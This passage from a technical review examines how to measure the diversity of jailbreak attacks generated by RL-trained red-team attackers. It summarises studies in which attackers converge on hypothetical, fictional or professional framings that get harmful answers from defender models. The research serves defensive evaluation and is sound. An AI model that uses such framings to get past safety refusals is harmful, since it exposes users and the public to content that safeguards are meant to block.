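Three invented sets of eight attacks show how the measures differ. The first has eight paraphrases of one idea, which share no words and have embeddings 0.1 apart. The second has four copies each of two unrelated attacks, whose embeddings are 1 apart. The third has eight different strategies, which also share no words and have embeddings all 0.5 apart.

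| Measure | Eight paraphrases | Two attacks, four copies of each | Eight strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average embedding distance | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Self-BLEU, against all other prompts at once | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Self-BLEU, averaged over pairs | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Prompts with a near-duplicate | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Effective number of strategies | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Archive cells filled | 1 | 2 | 8 |

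Self-BLEU and the near-duplicate share do not distinguish eight paraphrases from eight strategies. The average distance does, but it ranks two repeated attacks above eight different ones, much as it favoured a planted pattern and its inverse in the nine-pixel example. The measures in the last two rows are right in every case, but only because the test assumes that each strategy has its own category and that someone labels every prompt correctly.

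The average pairwise distance can be higher for clustered points than for evenly spread ones. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) placed 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. The average distance was highest, at 0.91, with four points in each corner, while an even spread scored only 0.71. They argue that a diversity score should rise when any distance grows, should count a duplicate as worse than any new item, and should change smoothly. None of the existing measures they reviewed meets all three conditions. They constructed two that do, but both take too long to compute for practical use.

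Measures of wording also give misleading results on real paraphrases. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) separates diversity of form from diversity of content. In its test, people wrote sets of responses that all varied in wording, but only some of the sets varied in meaning. A good measure of content diversity should give those sets higher scores.

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, show that Self-BLEU can rate paraphrases as more diverse than sentences with more varied content. In their example about a couple walking a dog, four near-identical paraphrases scored 0.593 on 1 minus Self-BLEU, where higher means more diverse, and the four more varied sentences scored 0.486. Measures of wording also gave high scores to nonsense made by shuffling words, although they were reliable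 on well-written text. Zhang and colleagues recommend measures based on meaning. They did not test attack prompts, but the problem with nonsense matters there because attackers can start producing gibberish.

A diversity measure becomes less informative once training optimizes for it. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) changed an attacker's reward to penalize prompts with similar wording. Wording similarity fell from 0.56 to 0.02 and the attacker still succeeded every time, but embedding similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.72. When the researchers read the prompts, they found the same underlying strategy throughout.

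### Random wording and varied strategy

Researchers at Microsoft had a similar problem when they tried to keep an attacker's choice of words random. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, introduced AdvGRPO, which trains an attacker and a defender in turn. It uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same goal. In its basic form, an attempt with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

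$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attacks succeed with a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes the successful prompts more likely, whether they use the same strategy or different ones.

The attackers became effective but settled on a few framings, usually presenting the request as material for a novel. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies. One was an entropy bonus on the first five tokens, which they expected to determine the attack strategy. The other, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), rescales the training updates to keep token entropy steady.

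To compare them, the researchers trained three attackers based on Qwen2.5-14B for 200 steps each and sampled eight attacks for every test goal. The defender, GPT-4.1, did not change during training.

| Measure | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy (nats) | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

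The entropy bonus slightly improved both diversity scores but lowered attack success by about ten points, a trade-off like the one in NAG's universal perturbations. OPEFO had little effect. When Bullwinkel and colleagues read samples from the attacker trained with the bonus, they found documentaries and training courses as well as novels, but every prompt still placed the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. They concluded that neither method had restored the variety of attack strategies. A slightly stronger bonus made the attacker's text incoherent.

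The distinction follows from how entropy adds up. If each prompt $X$ uses one strategy $S$, then

$$H(X)=H(S)+H(X\mid S)$$

The first term is the entropy of the strategy, and the second is the entropy of the wording once the strategy is fixed. An even choice among eight strategies adds 3 bits to a whole prompt, while choosing five words, each evenly from four synonyms, adds 10 bits. Swapping synonyms seldom makes an attack fail, but trying a new strategy often does. An entropy bonus rewards each bit equally, whether it comes from strategy or wording, so the attacker can gain more from varying its words than its strategy.

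Token entropy can even be higher for an attacker that uses fewer strategies. An attacker that always uses one strategy but chooses each of ten words evenly from two synonyms has an entropy of 1 bit per word. One that chooses evenly between two strategies and writes a fixed ten-word text for each has only 0.1 bits per word.

The conclusion about strategies comes from reading samples, because Bullwinkel and colleagues did not count them. Counting strategies with a list that had separate categories for fiction and professional training would have shown some improvement. The table also has no untrained attacker, so it does not show how much variety training removed.

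An attacker that mostly repeated one framing had a Self-BLEU score of 0.42. *VERA-V* (2025), which generates attacks on models that read both images and text, treats a similar score of about 0.44 as confirmation that its attacks cover several distinct kinds. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that a score in this range is weak evidence of diversity.

Narrow attacks may also limit what a defender learns. The best defender trained with AdvGRPO gave harmful answers to 4.7% of prompts from HarmBench, a standard test, but to 24.0% of prompts from a collection of jailbreaks shared online. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest the attacker's narrow range may be the reason for the gap.

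### Three runs with a success-only reward

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured the narrowing directly by comparing each attacker with its untrained version. The attacker was again Qwen2.5-14B, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a smaller open model. In each round, the attacker trained twice with GRPO, each time on 16 new attacks for each of 96 harmful goals. The defender then trained once to refuse attacks that had worked. A classifier judged whether each attack succeeded, and the attacker was rewarded only for success.

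After every attacker update, Tava sampled eight attacks for each of 26 other goals and calculated attack diversity retention:

$$\text{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

where $d_b(u)$ is the average embedding distance between attacks on goal $b$ after $u$ updates. In the second run, for example, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, so the attacker retained about 60% of its initial spread. Comparing only attacks on the same goal prevents differences between the goals from counting as variety.

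Before training, Tava set a criterion for narrowing. Retention and its whole 95% confidence interval had to be below 75%, first-try success had to have risen by at least ten percentage points, and the models had to pass some checks that they still worked properly. First-try success is the share of goals on which the first sampled attack worked against the untrained defender. None of the three runs met the criterion after four or eight rounds, but all three did after 12.

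| Run | Spread retained | Retained after matching for length | First-try success, before and after | Growth in attack length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 71% | 4% to 85% | 1.89 times |
| 2 | 61% | 68% | 0% to 58% | 1.16 times |
| 3 | 63% | 72% | 0% to 77% | 2.07 times |

The decline was uneven. In two runs, the spread first rose to 141% and 166% of its initial value. Run 1 later recovered from 66% to 83% within two updates before falling again. By the end, attacks were less varied than at the start for at least 22 of the 25 goals that Tava could compare. The share of near-duplicates had risen from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%, but most attacks still weren't close copies of one another.

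Training also partly replaced one dominant attack strategy with another. In the first three updates, 53% of successful attacks asked for the content in another format, and 14% used hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment. In the last three updates, hypothetical framing accounted for 63% of successful attacks.

The runs also differed in ways that the pooled figure of 63% does not show. After the last update, hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes in run 1 and 32% in run 3. Tava's entropy figures and shares imply that the effective number of strategies was about two in run 1 and four in run 3, although both attackers retained 63% of their spread. The strategy labels are not independent evidence, because the same embedding model assigned each attack to the nearest of seven short descriptions.

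### Length and the early stop

Longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings, even when the attacker is untrained. Before training, the average distance was 0.24 to 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and about 0.20 for the longest third. Suppose half of an attacker's pairs are initially short, at a distance of 0.25, and half are long, at 0.20. If it then writes only long attacks, the average falls from 0.225 to 0.20. Retention drops to 89% even though attacks of the same length are as varied as before.

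Tava therefore also compared pairs within bands of similar length, which raised retention to between 68% and 72%. This correction is incomplete because the longest band has no upper limit, and in two runs it contained at least 92% of the trained attacker's pairs for the second half of training. With length matching, all three confidence intervals extended above 75%, so no run would have met the criterion, but all three intervals stayed below 100%. Run 2 is the best evidence that length doesn't fully explain the loss of spread, because its attacks lengthened by only 16% and it retained the least spread.

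Tava ended training partly for budget reasons, but also after seeing that all three runs had confidence intervals below 75%. Because retention fluctuates, stopping when it measures low makes a low final reading more likely. The final checks used newly sampled attacks, but these came from the same attackers and goals, and 47% to 74% of the texts matched those from the previous measurement. The confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

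### What causes the narrowing?

These three runs cannot show the cause because they all used the same training method. None had a fixed defender or a reward for variety. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) added some of the missing comparisons. The defender kept training in one run and stayed fixed in another, and in a third the attacker learned at half the usual rate.

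| Run | Spread retained after 12 updates | After 24 updates | Share of attacks that worked after 12 updates | After 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender keeps training | 89.1% | 55.2% | 50.0% | 83.7% |
| Fixed defender | 49.6% | 51.9% | 61.1% | 67.3% |
| Half learning rate | 99.5% | 70.5% | 16.3% | 53.4% |

In one run, the attacker narrowed sharply against a fixed defender, so narrowing doesn't require a defender that adapts. That run can't show that training the defender delays the narrowing, as Tava suggests, because chance differences between runs were large early on. The first two runs in the table had identical settings for their first two updates, yet their retention already differed by 16 percentage points.

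In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a larger and more lasting benefit from a changing defender. They trained one model to play both attacker and defender, and compared it with an attacker trained against a fixed defender. A language model sorted about 250 attacks from each into 35 known tactics. With the fixed defender, the most common tactic accounted for 86.3% of attacks and the effective number of strategies was 1.9. With self-play, the figures were 29.8% and 4.6.

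The results may differ because Tava's defender received only about 12 optimisation steps per round. Liu and colleagues also gave their attacker varied prompts to rewrite, half of them harmless. Their comparison also includes failed attacks. The self-play attacker succeeded less often as its defender improved, so some of its extra variety may have come from failed attacks.

Tava thinks the success-only reward is the most likely cause of the diversity loss. At each of the 72 updates in the original three runs, successful attacks were closer together than the full set. In the follow-up, an attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its nearest neighbour in the previous batch had succeeded, even with a fixed defender. A method that reinforces success would therefore tend to concentrate on regions where attacks had already succeeded. However, this evidence is only correlational,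 because no run changed the reward and Tava did not measure whether an update made particular attacks more likely. The classifier's biases could also explain why some attacks succeed more often.

The follow-up also shows narrowing that other measures would miss. Near the end of each of the two runs at the normal learning rate, more than 80% of attacks began with the same four words. Yet a measure of shared three-word sequences barely changed, because attacks on the same goal shared few such sequences to begin with. In one of the original runs, the mix of strategies became more even while attacks within each strategy became more alike, so variety would have seemed to increase if judged by strategy entropy alone.

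### Reporting diversity at a stated success threshold

Attack success can rise as diversity falls, and vice versa, so neither measure is very informative alone. Beutel and colleagues reported both, and also published examples because they found diversity hard to measure.

Separate scores for success and diversity don't show whether the varied attacks are the ones that work. It is clearer to choose a success threshold $\beta$, report the share of attempts that reach it, and measure diversity only among those attempts. This describes the part of the working set that the attacker found. Padmakumar and colleagues measured diversity this way and found that successful attacks from the untrained model were, on average, slightly more varied than those from their best trained attackers.

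Tava's retention score instead includes every valid attack, whether or not it worked. In the original three runs, only 20 of the 624 attacks sampled from the untrained attackers worked, so nearly all the initial spread came from failures. The attackers lost 37% to 39% of that spread during training, but they did not necessarily lose the same share of their working attacks. They may have produced more kinds of working attacks and fewer kinds of failed ones.

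Comparing attackers at the same success rate can also reverse which one kept more of its spread. After 12 updates, the attacker trained at half the normal learning rate had kept 99.5% of its spread, while the one trained at the normal rate against a defender that kept training had kept 89.1%. But fewer of the half-rate attacker's attacks worked. When Tava averaged the measurements taken while 40% to 50% of attacks were succeeding, the half-rate attacker had kept 75% and the other 93%. Each average comes from only one to four measurements, but they suggest that slower training mainly postponed the loss of spread.

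Counts of strategies or archive cells are comparable only if each attacker contributes the same number of successful attacks, because a larger sample is more likely to include rare strategies. A strategy that makes up 3% of an attacker's successes has a 54% chance of being absent from a sample of 20, but would almost certainly appear in a sample of 5,000. Measuring diversity at several success thresholds would also show whether an attacker's variety comes mostly from attacks that barely succeed.
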